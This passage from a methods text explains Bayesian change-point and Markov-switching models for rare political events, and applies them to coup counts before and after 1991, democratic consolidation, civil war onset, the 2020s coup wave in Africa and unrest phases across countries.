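where Γ(m) is (m − 1)! for a whole number m. For the invented series this puts 45 percent on year 5, 17 percent on year 4, 13 percent on year 6 and 11 percent on year 7, with the remaining 14 percent spread over the other five dates.

Uncertainty about the date also affects the estimated rates. If the analyst knew that the break came after year 5, the posterior means would be 5.5 and 2.3 attempts a year. Averaged over all nine possible dates, they are 5.3 and 2.5. The averaged rates are closer together because a wrong date groups some high-rate years with the low-rate ones, or the reverse.

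The same formulas also measure the evidence that a break occurred. The series is 7.7 times as probable with one break as with none when we average over all possible dates and rates, compared with 125 times for the best-fitting date and rates. An analyst who had thought a break in this decade 10 percent likely would now put it at 46 percent. Cutting the weight of the prior on the rates to a quarter only lowers the ratio from 7.7 to 7.2.

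With several breaks, listing all combinations of dates becomes impractical again. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, solves this by treating the change points as moves between hidden states. The process starts in state 1. Each year it either stays where it is or moves to the next state up, and it can't go back. With one break, the yearly probabilities of moving are:

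| | To state 1 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | p | 1 − p |
| From state 2 | 0 | 1 |

The change point is the year in which the process leaves state 1. If the process stays in state 1 each year with probability p, the expected time before it leaves is 1/(1 − p) years, or ten years if p is 0.9. Each additional break requires another state with its own rate.

Chib's formulation allows a computer to draw plausible histories. Given provisional rates and probabilities of staying in each state, it works forward through the years, calculating the probability of each state from the data so far. It then works backward from the last year, drawing a state for each year, which gives a complete set of break dates. Given those dates, it draws a new rate for each segment from its gamma posterior, draws new probabilities of staying, and repeats the process with these new values. After thousands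 of rounds, the share of histories with a break after a particular year estimates the posterior probability of a break at that date.

The probability of staying in the last state is 1. A forecast from the fitted model therefore assumes no further breaks and holds the hazard constant at the most recent rate.

### Breaks in causes, hazards and the number of states

Political scientists often want to know whether a cause's effect has changed, which in a hazard model means a change in the coefficient b. *A Bayesian Change Point Model for Historical Time Series Analysis* (Western and Kleykamp 2004) treats the date of such a change as unknown. Researchers had commonly chosen a date, split the data there, and reported coefficients as if the date were certain. Western and Kleykamp instead average over the possible dates, so uncertainty about the date widens the uncertainty about the coefficients.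 Their example is real wage growth in 18 rich countries from 1965 to 1992. *Explaining the OECD wage slowdown* (Western and Healy 1999) had already used Bayesian methods to find a structural break over nearly the same period, and had found some evidence before 1975 for both market and institutional explanations of wage growth.

Wage growth is a continuous quantity, but a coup either happens in a given country-year or does not, and a democracy lasts for some length of time before it falls. Spirling (2007), in *Bayesian Approaches for Limited Dependent Variable Change Point Problems*, showed how to estimate change points in count, binary and duration data, with applications from American politics, comparative politics and international political economy. For binary data, a probability of an event before the break and another after it take the place of the two Poisson rates. For durations, the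 likelihood with a constant hazard on each side is

λ0^d0 · exp(−λ0 · T0) · λ1^d1 · exp(−λ1 · T1),

where d0 and d1 are the numbers of breakdowns before and after the break and T0 and T1 are the country-years at risk. A democracy that lives through the break adds time to both sides.

This has the same form as the Poisson model, and it shows that a few breakdowns provide little evidence of whether the hazard changed. The earlier example had ten breakdowns in 1,000 country-years. If two more follow in the next 500, the estimated hazard falls by 60 percent, from 0.01 to 0.004, but the likelihood-ratio statistic is only 1.7. That would be too small to reject a constant hazard even if the analyst had known the date of the possible change in advance.

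Spirling left multiple change points mainly to future work. Park then extended Chib's model to binary, ordinal, count and panel data, according to the survey of the field in Park and Yamauchi (2022), *Change-Point Detection and Regularization in Time Series Cross-Sectional Data Analysis*. Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård have used change-point methods to study democratization and the survival of democracies.

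In Chib's model the analyst must choose the number of states in advance, usually by fitting several versions and comparing them. Blackwell (2018), in *Game changers*, estimates the number of states along with the dates of the changes. In Blackwell's model the process can stay in its current state, return to an earlier one or enter a new one, with a bias towards staying that discourages needless switching. Because the process can return to earlier states, the model strictly speaking belongs with the Markov-switching models.

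Blackwell tested the method on daily contributions to Herman Cain, a candidate for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. Without any information about the campaign, the model placed changes at Cain's victory in a Florida straw poll in September 2011 and at the publication of sexual misconduct allegations that November. This is encouraging, but a campaign has so many events that researchers can often find one to match an estimated date.

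Blackwell's second application is closer to the problem of rare political violence. It uses the monthly numbers of people killed or wounded by terrorism from 1970 to 2015, and finds a fairly stable pattern during the Cold War and a much less stable one after 1991. But some of the estimated change points isolate single extreme months, such as September 2001, and so are not structural breaks in the sense of lasting changes.

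### Models that presuppose a break

A model with exactly one change point always produces a date, even if the rate never changed. Suppose the ten counts in the invented series had come in the order 6, 2, 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2, 5, 2. With the same priors, the most probable date is after year 9, but its probability is only 16 percent, and each of the other eight possible dates has a probability of at least 8 percent. An analyst who reported only the most probable date would hide how uncertain it is.

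The remedy is to add a no-break model to the comparison. The reordered series is 0.77 times as probable under the one-break model as under the no-break model, which is slight evidence against a break. The evidence is weak because the two models are nearly identical when the rates before and after the break are close.

Comparing models can give the wrong number of breaks. Park and Yamauchi simulated panel data with no, one or two breaks and fitted models with different numbers of breaks to each dataset. Their criterion for choosing among models generally worked, but it sometimes selected two breaks when the data contained one. Blackwell's approach can also overestimate the number. An extra break is therefore weak evidence of a real change unless it also improves predictions of data not used to fit the model.

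### Clusters that look like breaks

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Counts of political events often vary more than that, because one coup may encourage another or several countries may enter a crisis together. Statisticians call this overdispersion. A Poisson change-point model can account for a burst of events only by raising the rate, so it may place one break before a bad year and another after it.

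Suppose a region averages three coup attempts a year. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of nine or more in a year is 0.4 percent. If the variance is twice the mean, the probability can be about 3.3 percent, so such a year should occur about once every thirty years even if the underlying rate never changed.

Blackwell deals with this by replacing the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial. Each year's rate gets its own random multiplier, and the variance becomes

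λ + λ²/ρ,

where a small ρ means a lot of extra variation and a very large ρ brings back the Poisson model. Each hidden state can have its own ρ. In simulations, Blackwell found that the Poisson version got both the number and the dates of the breaks wrong when the data were overdispersed.

A rougher correction divides the likelihood-ratio statistic by the variance-to-mean ratio within the segments. The invented counts are unusually regular and need no such correction. But if real counts with the same averages had twice the Poisson variance, the statistic of 9.7 would fall to about 4.8, well below 8.86.

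The negative binomial's multipliers are independent from year to year, so they can explain one bad year better than five in a row. If crises typically last several years, the model may still wrongly classify one as a break. It can also fail to detect a real change that has lasted only a year or two, since extra variation would explain the same counts.

### If everything changes all the time

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to testing whether a series contains a change point, because he thinks something changes at every moment and the answer is always yes. He would rather estimate the size of the change as a continuous parameter that can be near zero. If the model needs sudden jumps, it can allow a change in every period and give the changes a long-tailed distribution, so that most are tiny and a few are large.

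Much of this is right for forecasting coups. Knowing that the rate has changed helps a forecaster much less than knowing whether it fell by 5 percent or by half. The Bayesian model can be used to estimate the size of the fall directly. In the invented series, assuming one break and the priors above, there is about a 90 percent probability that the rate fell by more than a quarter and about a 60 percent probability that it at least halved. Park and Yamauchi describe the problem much as Gelman does, asking for methods that separate major shifts in parameters from minor ones that researchers should treat as noise.

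Change-point models are most misleading when change is gradual. Amano and Nakajima, in *Estimating Waves of Temporal Heterogeneity*, simulated 100 units over 50 periods, with a coefficient that fell gradually from 10 to 0 between periods 11 and 40. The change-point model estimated that the coefficient averaged 7.7 in the first ten periods and 1.8 in the last ten, a fall of 5.9 instead of 10. It therefore found an effect in the last ten periods, when the true coefficient was 0. A model in which the coefficient takes a small random step every period estimated a fall of 10.5.

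When Amano and Nakajima made the coefficient drop all at once, both models estimated the size of the fall about right, at 10.2 and 10.5, but the change-point model estimated the level more precisely. Its 95 percent interval for the coefficient in the first ten periods ran from 9.2 to 10.8, compared with 7.9 to 11.8 for the drifting model. Amano and Nakajima also warn that a coefficient free to move every period may follow noise in the data.

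Some changes happen in a single step. If a building manager resets the heating schedule, electricity use jumps the next morning, and a model that allows only small daily changes will take time to catch up. A new constitution or the abolition of an army could change a coup hazard just as abruptly. When there is a known mechanism like this, a change point describes the change well, and the analyst can still allow for a jump close to zero. Without one, it is safer to fit a drifting model alongside the change-point model and check whether they give similar estimates of the current rate, which is what a forecast needs.

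## Breaks found in past coup and democracy data

The end of the Cold War is the best candidate for a structural break in the coup record. The Soviet Union collapsed for reasons that had little to do with coups, and its collapse changed how Western governments responded to coups. An analyst can therefore date the break from history instead of searching for it in the coup counts.

### Coups before and after 1991

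Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, count 167 successful coups from 1960 to 1990 and 43 from 1991 to 2004. The average fell 43 percent, from 5.4 a year to 3.1, even though the number of countries grew. These counts leave out failed attempts, include seizures of power by rebels, and allow at most one coup per country per year, so they can't be combined with Powell and Thyne's.

The two totals give a likelihood-ratio statistic of 12.0 for a change in the rate. This exceeds the 5 percent threshold of 3.84 for a break date chosen from outside the data, and would also exceed the threshold of 8.86 if the analyst had searched the data for the date. If the variance of yearly counts is twice what a Poisson distribution implies, the statistic falls to 6.0 and passes only the lower threshold.

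The decline in coups was probably gradual. Goemans and Marinov note that American policy began to turn against coups in the 1980s, especially in the Americas, and they think this explains some of that decade's decline. New and unstable states then pushed up the number of coups in 1991 and 1992. A single break in 1991 therefore simplifies a decline that took a decade or more.

The aftermath of coups changed much more sharply than their number. Competitive elections followed within five years in 25 percent of cases before 1991 and in 74 percent afterwards. An election counts as competitive if more than one party can run and the leader's own office is at stake. The likelihood-ratio statistic for this change is about 35, roughly three times the one for the change in the number of coups. In both periods, the coup's leader was out of power after more than three quarters of these elections.

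Goemans and Marinov explain both changes with a simple model of a plotter's choice. The status quo is worth s to the plotter. A coup succeeds with probability p and is worth nothing if it fails. After a success, the plotter can call elections, which are worth m, or try to hold on to power, which works with probability k and is then worth 1. The plotter holds on if k is greater than m, and attempts the coup in the first place if

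p · max(k, m) > s.

Suppose p and m are both 0.5 and k is 0.8. An attempt is then worth 0.4, and anyone with a status quo worth less than that will try to seize power and keep it. Now suppose Western donors start cutting aid to military rulers, which lowers k to 0.4. An attempt is now worth 0.25. Plotters whose status quo is worth between 0.25 and 0.4 no longer attempt a coup, and those below 0.25 still do but call elections if it succeeds. This change in k alone makes coups rarer and elections after them more common.

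### How strong the evidence for Western pressure is

If the explanation is right, countries that depend on Western aid should hold elections sooner after a coup, but only since 1991. Goemans and Marinov tested this on country-years after a coup in which no competitive election had yet followed, 984 of them before 1991 and 301 from 1991 to 2001. The coefficient on aid dependence was −0.2 (standard error 1.7) in the earlier period and 2.7 (standard error 0.8) in the later one. In the later period, the yearly chance of an election was 12 percent in countries with very low aid dependence and 30 percent in those with very high dependence.

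Establishing a break requires testing whether the two periods' coefficients differ. An effect that is significant only in the later period isn't enough, because the earlier estimate may be imprecise. The coefficients differ by 3.0, with a standard error of 1.9 if the periods are treated as independent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12 percent of the time.

The coefficient for former French colonies changed more clearly, from −0.8 to 0.9, a difference about three times its standard error. Goemans and Marinov suggest that France had begun to use economic conditions, and perhaps the threat of force, to press for a return to elections. Outside pressure may therefore have mattered even if aid was not its main channel. Western aid did fall by an average of 20 percent after coups in the later period, whereas coups had not affected it before.

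The evidence that pressure also reduced the number of coups is weaker. If pressure had this effect, aid-dependent countries should have had fewer coups after 1991 than similar countries with less aid. The estimated effect is slightly positive, with a standard error twice its size, so it doesn't show whether pressure reduced coups. Goemans and Marinov accept that growing wealth and more professional armies probably contributed to the decline in coups.

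Their draft also shows a clearer break in the causes of coups, though they don't discuss it. Before 1991, electoral democracies had about the same odds of a successful coup as other countries with similar wealth, growth and coup history. From 1991 to 2001, their odds were 83 percent lower. The difference between the two periods' coefficients is nearly three times its standard error. A forecaster in 1990 who relied on the old relationship would have greatly overestimated electoral democracies' risk of a successful coup. *Coups and Democracy*, the version published in the *British Journal of Political Science*, keeps the dividing line at 1991 and the argument about Western pressure.

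### Estimating the date with confidence sets

Goemans and Marinov chose the date of their break in advance, whereas Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård (2021) estimate the date from the data and report every year that remains plausible.

For each candidate year, they compare the best model with a break in that year to the best model with a break in any year. The deviance is twice the difference in log likelihood between the two. They then simulate many datasets with a break in the candidate year and calculate the deviance in each. If the deviance in the real data is larger than 95 percent of the simulated ones, they drop the year. The remaining years form the 95 percent confidence set. In the invented series of ten annual coup counts used earlier, year 4 has a deviance of 2.4 and year 1 a deviance of 8.6, so year 4 would probably stay in the set and year 1 would probably be dropped.

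The set contains only a few years when the break is clear, but it may contain nearly every year if there was no break. Hermansen and colleagues therefore also test whether any parameter changed at all, and calculate a separate confidence interval for the size of the change.

They applied the method to the relationship between income and democracy from 1789 to 2015, measuring democracy with V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The worldwide confidence set contained only one year, 1989. After that year, higher income was associated with a larger yearly gain in democracy, but a country with twice the income of another would gain only about 0.0007 points a year more than under the old relationship.

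The break varies widely by region. In Eastern Europe and the Soviet area it also came in 1989, but was eleven times as large as the worldwide break. In Western Europe and North America the best-fitting date was 1944, and the change was twice the worldwide one. In the Middle East and North Africa the confidence set for the break date included every year, and the estimated change was close to zero. Hermansen and colleagues suggest that Soviet power had kept both rich and poor countries in Eastern Europe autocratic, so income could make a difference only once that power was gone.

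These results concern the level of democracy, which can rise or fall without a breakdown, so they don't show that the hazard of breakdown changed in 1989. Hermansen and colleagues also warn that democracy may affect income, in which case the correlation between the two could change even if income's effect on democracy did not.

### When the change is gradual or staggered

Hermansen and colleagues tried the method on simulated data, where they knew what had changed. Each simulation tracks the average democracy score of one or more imaginary countries over a century.

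| Change built into the data | What the method found |
|---|---|
| One jump in 1950, shared by ten countries | A 95 percent set of 1948 to 1953 |
| A gradual rise over 8 or 16 years | Roughly the right date, with a wider set for the slower rise |
| The same jump in two countries, 35 years apart | A set covering most years from 1935 to 1975, with 1957 as the best date |
| A rise in 1934 and an equal fall in 1964 | Both dates, but only about half the true size |
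| A rise in 1934 and a fall 70 percent as large in 1964 | Mainly the larger change |

The gradual changes caused little trouble, whereas in Amano and Nakajima's simulations a change-point model badly underestimated a slow decline. Speed probably explains the difference. Their simulated decline lasted 30 of 50 periods, while even the slower rise here took only 16 of 100 years.

Staggered changes are more worrying for research on coups, because countries rarely change at the same time. In the simulation with two countries, the best break date was 1957, when neither country changed. When Hermansen and colleagues analysed the countries separately and then combined the results, they estimated the size of the change much more reliably. This requires enough data on each country or region, but a single country seldom has enough coups or breakdowns.

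Like the sup test, the method works poorly near the ends of a series, so Hermansen and colleagues left out the earliest and latest years. Their worldwide search for a change in the effect of income stopped at 2002, although the data ran to 2015.

### A supposed break that the data could not confirm

Albertus (2017) argued that agriculture based on cheap labour became less dangerous to democracy around 1974, when the "third wave" of democratisation began. Large landowners who depend on such labour have reason to fear democracy, but land reform, financial globalisation and rural civil wars may have weakened these landowners or their motives for opposing it. Albertus split the post-war data at 1974 and found a robust link between labour-dependent agriculture and democratic breakdown only in the earlier period.

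Hermansen and colleagues let the date of the change vary between 1968 and 1980. The best estimate was 1972, but they could not rule out any other year in that range. The estimated change in the coefficient was −1.1, with a 95 percent interval from about −3.5 to +1.5, so the data don't show whether the coefficient rose or fell. As with the effect of aid on elections, finding significance in only one period had made the evidence for a change look stronger than it was.

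This doesn't show that the relationship was stable, since the interval also allows for a large change. Hermansen and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to missing data and the rarity of democratic breakdowns. The income study used a score that could change every year in every country, while the study of democratic survival had to rely on few transitions.

### A break in a democracy's age

Researchers can also date a change point by the number of years since a country became a democracy. Political scientists often use "consolidation" loosely to mean that a democracy has become secure, but Svolik defines it as a large and lasting fall in the risk of breakdown at a particular age. He infers consolidation from how long democracies survive rather than measuring it directly. Using this method, he finds that the yearly risk of a breakdown by coup falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two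 decades, with no comparable fall for incumbent takeovers.

When many new democracies reach their twentieth year together, the drop in coups can look like a structural break in calendar time. Suppose 40 countries became democratic in 1990. At Svolik's rates, coups would end about 1.2 of these democracies in the first year. By 2010 about 22 would be left, and the number ended by coups would drop from about 0.7 a year to about 0.1. A change-point model that doesn't include age would wrongly find a break in 2010. To distinguish an age effect from a calendar-time break, the analyst needs democracies that reached their twentieth year in different decades.

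Part of the fall could also come from selection. Suppose half of all new democracies have a constant yearly coup hazard of 5.5 percent and the other half a constant 0.5 percent. The average hazard starts at 3 percent and drops to about 1.8 percent among the survivors after twenty years, because many of the fragile democracies have fallen to coups. With these invented figures, selection lowers the hazard gradually and by much less than Svolik finds. A more uneven mix could account for more of the fall.

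The result for incumbent takeovers rests on only 27 cases. If democracies had spent equal time below and above the age of twenty, a sixfold fall in takeover risk at that age, like the one for coups, would give a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 15. A halving of the risk would give about 3, which is too small to detect even with the break age fixed in advance. Svolik's data are therefore good evidence that the risk of takeover doesn't fall as steeply with age as the risk of a coup, but older democracies could still be somewhat safer from takeovers.

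### No break in the causes of civil war

Many observers thought that the end of the Cold War had also changed the causes of civil war, because the superpowers no longer suppressed conflicts in their client states. Luo and Choi (2021), in *Economic development, population and civil war*, tested this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 1999. They model the probability that a civil war begins in a country in a given year using income per person, population, whether a war was already under way the year before, and a fixed characteristic of each country. The baseline and the effects of the first three can vary from year to year.

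A few years looked unusual in the plots. For example, the baseline stood out in 1948, 1991 and 1992, and the last two dates match the end of the Cold War. But Luo and Choi found no statistically significant difference between any year's coefficients and their average over the whole period, or between the unusual years' coefficients and those of the year before. They also compared the model with one whose coefficients never change, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity, and the two scored the same. They conclude that the causes of civil war were stable.

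Luo and Choi's tests were not well suited to finding a lasting but moderate change. They compared single years with the overall average or with the year before, not the whole period after 1991 with the whole period before it. Suppose civil wars began at a rate of two a year until 1990 and four a year from 1991 to 1999. A single year with four new wars would be weak evidence of a change, since a rate of two produces four or more in about one year out of seven, but all nine years together would give a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 11. Their model also assumes that each year's coefficients come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for unusual years towards the average.

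The study is still evidence against a very large break. The number of new wars rose in the early 1990s, but so did the number of independent states, so the count could have risen without any change in the causes. The findings are also compatible with the failure of forecasting models that Bowlsby and colleagues documented, because the study's data end in 1999 and the models failed after 2004.

### Coups since 2020

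The newest entry in Powell and Thyne's data, so far added only tentatively, is a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. Soldiers fought forces loyal to the country's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, for several hours across the capital, according to *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026). *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (The National, 2026) described the event as a mutiny. If the soldiers wanted better conditions and not Tchiani's removal, it would not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt.

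The wave began with a successful coup in Mali in August 2020. Inkstick Media (2022) lists six successful coups between February 2021 and February 2022, in Myanmar, Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan and Burkina Faso, and three failed attempts, in Niger, Sudan and Guinea-Bissau. Five of the successful coups took place in 2021, as World Politics Review's *Don't Blame Contagion for the Resurgence in Coups* (2022) confirms. Modern Ghana's *The Paradox Of Power* adds a second coup in Burkina Faso in September 2022, coups in Niger and Gabon in 2023, a coup in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025 and a failed attempt in Benin that December.

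The latest attempt in Niger brings the total to at least 16 events: one in 2020, seven in 2021, three in 2022, two in 2023, two in 2025 and one by the end of August 2026. The yearly counts are also minimums, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole period.

The standard datasets give different counts of coups. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, a version of their data that ends in 2015, contains 474 successful and failed coups since 1950, or 7.2 a year. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which starts in 1945, has 880, or about 11 a year, and also records plots that never became attempts. In January 2025 the Cline Center added 94 events, 66 of which came from events that Powell and Thyne had rejected. It added another 67 in February 2026. If researchers search recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, that difference will create a break in the data.

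Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen coups in the decade to 2010, which provides a baseline for the recent wave. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* uses their data to give averages for Africa, and counts nine attempts in West and Central Africa in the roughly three years up to the July 2023 coup in Niger.

| Period | Coups and attempts counted | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2015 | Worldwide | 7.2 |
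| Decade to 2010 | Worldwide | about 3.5 |
| February 2021–February 2022 | Worldwide | 9 |
| 1960–2000 | Africa | about 4 |
| 2001–2019 | Africa | about 2 |
| About 2020 to July 2023 | West and Central Africa only | about 3 |

The year from February 2021 looks extreme compared with the decade to 2010, but not compared with the long-run average. At a rate of 3.5 events a year, the chance of nine or more in a given year is 1 percent. But observers picked these twelve months after the fact because they contained so many coups, which explains part of the apparent jump. Over twenty years at the same rate, the chance that some twelve-month period contains at least nine events is roughly 50 percent, by a standard approximation.

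The African figures have the same problem. At two attempts a year, we would expect six in three years, and the chance of nine or more is 15 percent. Adding Sudan's two events of 2021, which were outside West and Central Africa, raises the count from nine to eleven, and the chance of eleven or more is 4 percent. However, the period begins and ends with a coup, which exaggerates the rate.

A fairer test would count only the events that came after someone suggested that the rate had changed. In October 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of an "epidemic" of coups. Africa has had at least eight attempts since then. The old rate of two a year would have produced about ten, so the result depends on how many attempts the count of eight misses.

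### Contagion, vulnerable countries or a break

Contagion could produce such a cluster without a break if each coup raised the hazard in neighbouring countries for a year or two. Some observers think plotters learn tactics from coups abroad. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* describes this as unlikely for the coups of 2021, but suggests that plotters may have learned that other countries would do little to punish a coup.

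Contagion is hard to distinguish from a shared cause. *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2023) points out that a disease can become common because many people live in the same unhealthy conditions, without spreading between them. In *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) argue that earlier studies could not separate contagion from shared shocks or from the clustering of coup-prone countries. They tested for contagion with different sets of other variables in the model and found no good evidence of it for coups. *Benin's failed coup* (Modern Ghana), by the scholar who maintains the Colpus coup dataset, nonetheless lists contagion as one of three likely causes of the attempt, along with growing autocracy and jihadist violence.

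Much of the wave took place in a few vulnerable countries. Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Sudan and Guinea-Bissau had 11 of the 16 events. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Naunihal Singh argues that the countries in the 2021–22 cluster were vulnerable because they had recent successful coups, low economic development and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. One coup makes the next more likely. Burkina Faso's army seized power in January 2022 because the government was losing to insurgents, and eight months later another group of officers used the same justification to overthrow the new ruler. In a hazard model that includes recent coups as a cause, such a chain raises the hazard without a break in the parameters.

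Benin fits this explanation less well. It had gone without a coup attempt since January 1975, and its economy grew by 7.5 percent in 2025. A change in the parameters will become more plausible if coups spread to more countries without a recent history of them. One failed attempt is not enough evidence of such a change, especially because Benin had become more autocratic since 2016.

The best argument for a break is that outside pressure has weakened, as Singh believes. In Goemans and Marinov's model, weaker pressure would raise a plotter's chance of keeping power and so undo the change of the 1990s. The response in Benin is evidence against this weakening, since Nigeria sent fighter jets and the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, deployed troops against the plotters.

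Elections after coups changed more in the 1990s than the number of coups did, so a reversal may also be easier to detect in them. If the pressure to hold elections has weakened, the share of coups that lead to competitive elections within five years should fall well below 74 percent. Niger's rulers were still in power three years after their coup. The coups of 2021 reach the five-year mark during 2026, so researchers can soon compare this first large group with the coups of the 1990s.

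## Markov-switching models: hidden states that can come and go

In a Markov-switching model, the process can return to a state it has left, so data from earlier periods in that state help to estimate the current hazard. If the coups since 2020 mark a return to the conditions of the 1970s, for example, the model can use data from both periods. A change-point model would treat the recent years as a new regime and estimate their hazard from those years alone. The economist James Hamilton popularized the Markov-switching approach in 1989 with a model of American economic growth, whose two hidden states roughly matched expansions and recessions.

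### Updating the state one year at a time

The model needs an event probability for each hidden state and the probabilities of moving between states. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance of a coup attempt in a calm year and a 10 percent chance in a dangerous one. Nobody can observe the state directly, and the analyst starts with a 5 percent prior that it is dangerous. If an attempt occurs, the posterior probability is

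0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.34.

If the year is quiet, the probability of the dangerous state falls only to 4.6 percent, because a quiet year is nearly as probable in that state (0.90) as in the calm one (0.99). An attempt is ten times as probable in the dangerous state as in the calm one (0.10 versus 0.01), so if the state never changed, it would take about 24 quiet years to cancel the evidence from a single attempt.

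But the state may change before the next year begins. The transition matrix gives the probability of each move:

| | To calm | To dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| From calm | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| From dangerous | 0.19 | 0.81 |

A country can be in the dangerous state next year either by staying there or by moving there from the calm state. After an attempt, the probability that it will be in the dangerous state next year is 0.345 × 0.81 + 0.655 × 0.01, or 0.286. The chance of another attempt next year is then 0.286 × 0.10 + 0.714 × 0.01, or 3.6 percent, up from 1.45 percent before the first attempt.

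The Hamilton filter repeats these two steps each year, first updating on that year's data and then applying the transition matrix. The table shows the filter applied to an invented sequence of years.

| Year | Probability of dangerous state beforehand | Forecast chance of an attempt | What happened | Probability of dangerous state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% | Attempt | 34% |
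| 2 | 29% | 3.6% | Quiet | 27% |
| 3 | 22% | 3.0% | Quiet | 21% |
| 4 | 18% | 2.6% | Attempt | 68% |
| 5 | 55% | 6.0% | | |

The second attempt raises the probability much further than the first because the analyst was already more suspicious.

The matrix also determines how long each state lasts. As in Chib's model, the expected stay is 1 divided by the yearly probability of leaving, which is 5.3 years for the dangerous state and 100 for the calm one. In the long run, moves into and out of the dangerous state must balance, so the country spends 5 percent of its years there, which is the prior used in this example.

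In practice the analyst has to estimate these probabilities. The likelihood of the whole series is the product of the filter's probabilities for what happened each year, and a computer can search for the values that maximize it. For the four years in the table, the likelihood is 1.7 times what a constant yearly probability of 1.45 percent would give. The model fits better because the two attempts came close together, and this clustering is the main evidence for switching in a record of events.

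### A state with no way back

If we change the 0.19 in the matrix to 0 and the 0.81 to 1, the dangerous state becomes absorbing, meaning the country can never leave it. The result is a change-point model with one break, the forward-only chain that Chib used.

The forecast depends heavily on whether the process can leave the dangerous state. After the attempt in year 1, the switching model gives a 20 percent chance of at least one further attempt in the next ten years. If the dangerous state is absorbing, the chance is 31 percent. A constant yearly probability of 1.45 percent gives 14 percent. We can't tell from the single attempt which forecast is right, because all the evidence about leaving the dangerous state comes from earlier visits to it.

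A power seizure that nobody could reverse would also be an absorbing state, but this state is a form of government that everyone can see. Suppose a democracy has a 1.45 percent chance of falling each year, and a fallen democracy has a 10 percent chance of being restored each year. After fifty years, the probability that the country is a dictatorship is 13 percent. If restoration is impossible, the probability is 52 percent and keeps rising towards 100 percent. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the chance of restoration as well as how often seizures happen.

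Data cannot establish that a state is absorbing. If a new kind of dictatorship has lasted 30 years without ending, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on its yearly chance of ending, so its expected length could still be as short as ten years. A claim that a seizure of power would be permanent therefore needs an argument for why the usual ways out would be closed.

### Letting a measured cause drive the switching

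The probabilities in the matrix can themselves depend on a measured cause z. A common form for the yearly probability p of moving from calm to dangerous is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = g + h·z.

With g = −4.6, p is 1 percent when z is 0. If h = 0.69, each one-unit increase in z doubles the odds of moving from the calm state to the dangerous one. When z is 3, p is therefore 7.5 percent, and the expected length of a calm period falls from 100 years to 13. If z stays at 3, the share of dangerous years eventually rises from 5 to 28 percent and the average chance of an attempt rises from 1.45 to 3.5 percent a year, although the chance within each state is unchanged. The variable z could be inflation, a foreign power's aid policy or a measure of AI capability.

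Because the cause acts through the hidden state, its effect is delayed. In this example, the risk takes five years to complete about four fifths of its rise and would stay high for some years after z returned to 0. An ordinary hazard model, in which z acts directly on the event probability, would put the whole effect in the first year.

Estimating h requires many moves between states. With the matrix above, 50 countries followed for 70 years would enter the dangerous state about 33 times, and the analyst would have to infer each of these moves from the pattern of coups.

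### Hidden states of civil unrest

*Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time* (Braha, 2023) fits a model of this kind to data on 170 countries from 1946 to 2017, taken mainly from *New York Times* reports. Each event adds points to a country's total for the year: 10 for an anti-government demonstration, 20 for a general strike, purge or government crisis, 25 for a riot or assassination, 100 for guerrilla warfare and 150 for a revolution. Braha rescales the total, takes its logarithm and calls the result the magnitude. The model assumes that in each hidden state the magnitude follows a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation.

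The model for Spain has two states. Magnitude has a mean of 8.37 (standard deviation 0.35) in the high-intensity state and 6.84 (standard deviation 0.96) in the low-intensity state. A typical year scores about 345 points in the high state and 75 in the low one, equivalent to roughly 35 demonstrations and seven or eight, respectively. From one year to the next, Spain has a 94 percent chance of staying in the high state and an 87 percent chance of staying in the low one. The expected stays are therefore about 17 and 8 years, and in the long run Spain would spend about two thirds of its time in the high state.

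Braha uses Spain to warn against reading too much into a single bad year. A magnitude of 8.76 could be an ordinary fluctuation in the low state, even though it is two standard deviations above that state's average and looks like the start of a wave of unrest. If Spain was certainly in the low state last year, the filter starts with a 13 percent chance that it has since moved to the high state. That magnitude is 11 times as probable in the high state as in the low state, which raises the chance to 62 percent. A second such year would raise the chance to 95 percent.

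The same warning applies to famous episodes. Egypt's peaks of violence in 1954, 1986, 1992 and 1993 fall within the low-intensity state, and the country enters the high-intensity state only in late 2010, at the start of the Arab Spring. Iran's protests after the 2009 election belong to a low-intensity period that lasted from 1982 to 2015. However, Braha finds the most probable sequence of states from the whole record, so the years after an event help classify it. An analyst in early 2011 would have had only the filter, which uses data available up to that point and is less certain.

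Two hidden states fit best in 81 countries and three in another five. In the other 64, a single state was enough, meaning that each year's magnitude is an independent draw from one distribution. The results support switching in only 86 of 150 countries, although Braha describes them as evidence of hidden phases in the vast majority. But Braha chose the number of states with a criterion that penalizes every additional parameter. With 72 yearly observations, the best two-state model had to make the data more than 40,000 times as probable as the best one-state model did, so some of the 64 countries may have switched without leaving enough evidence.

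Braha also checked the fit by comparing the distribution of the real magnitudes with the distribution the model generates. The model passed in a wide range of countries. But this comparison ignores the order of the years, so a model that picked the state at random each year, regardless of the previous year's state, could generate the same distribution. The check supports the idea that years of unrest come in different types, but gives little evidence that the types persist.

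High-intensity periods most often last about four years, but some last more than fifty. Braha found no significant difference between continents in the length of these periods or in how much worse unrest was in the high state than in the low one, and suggests that general mechanisms may govern unrest everywhere. But he could have missed moderate differences, because only about twenty countries per continent switched states.

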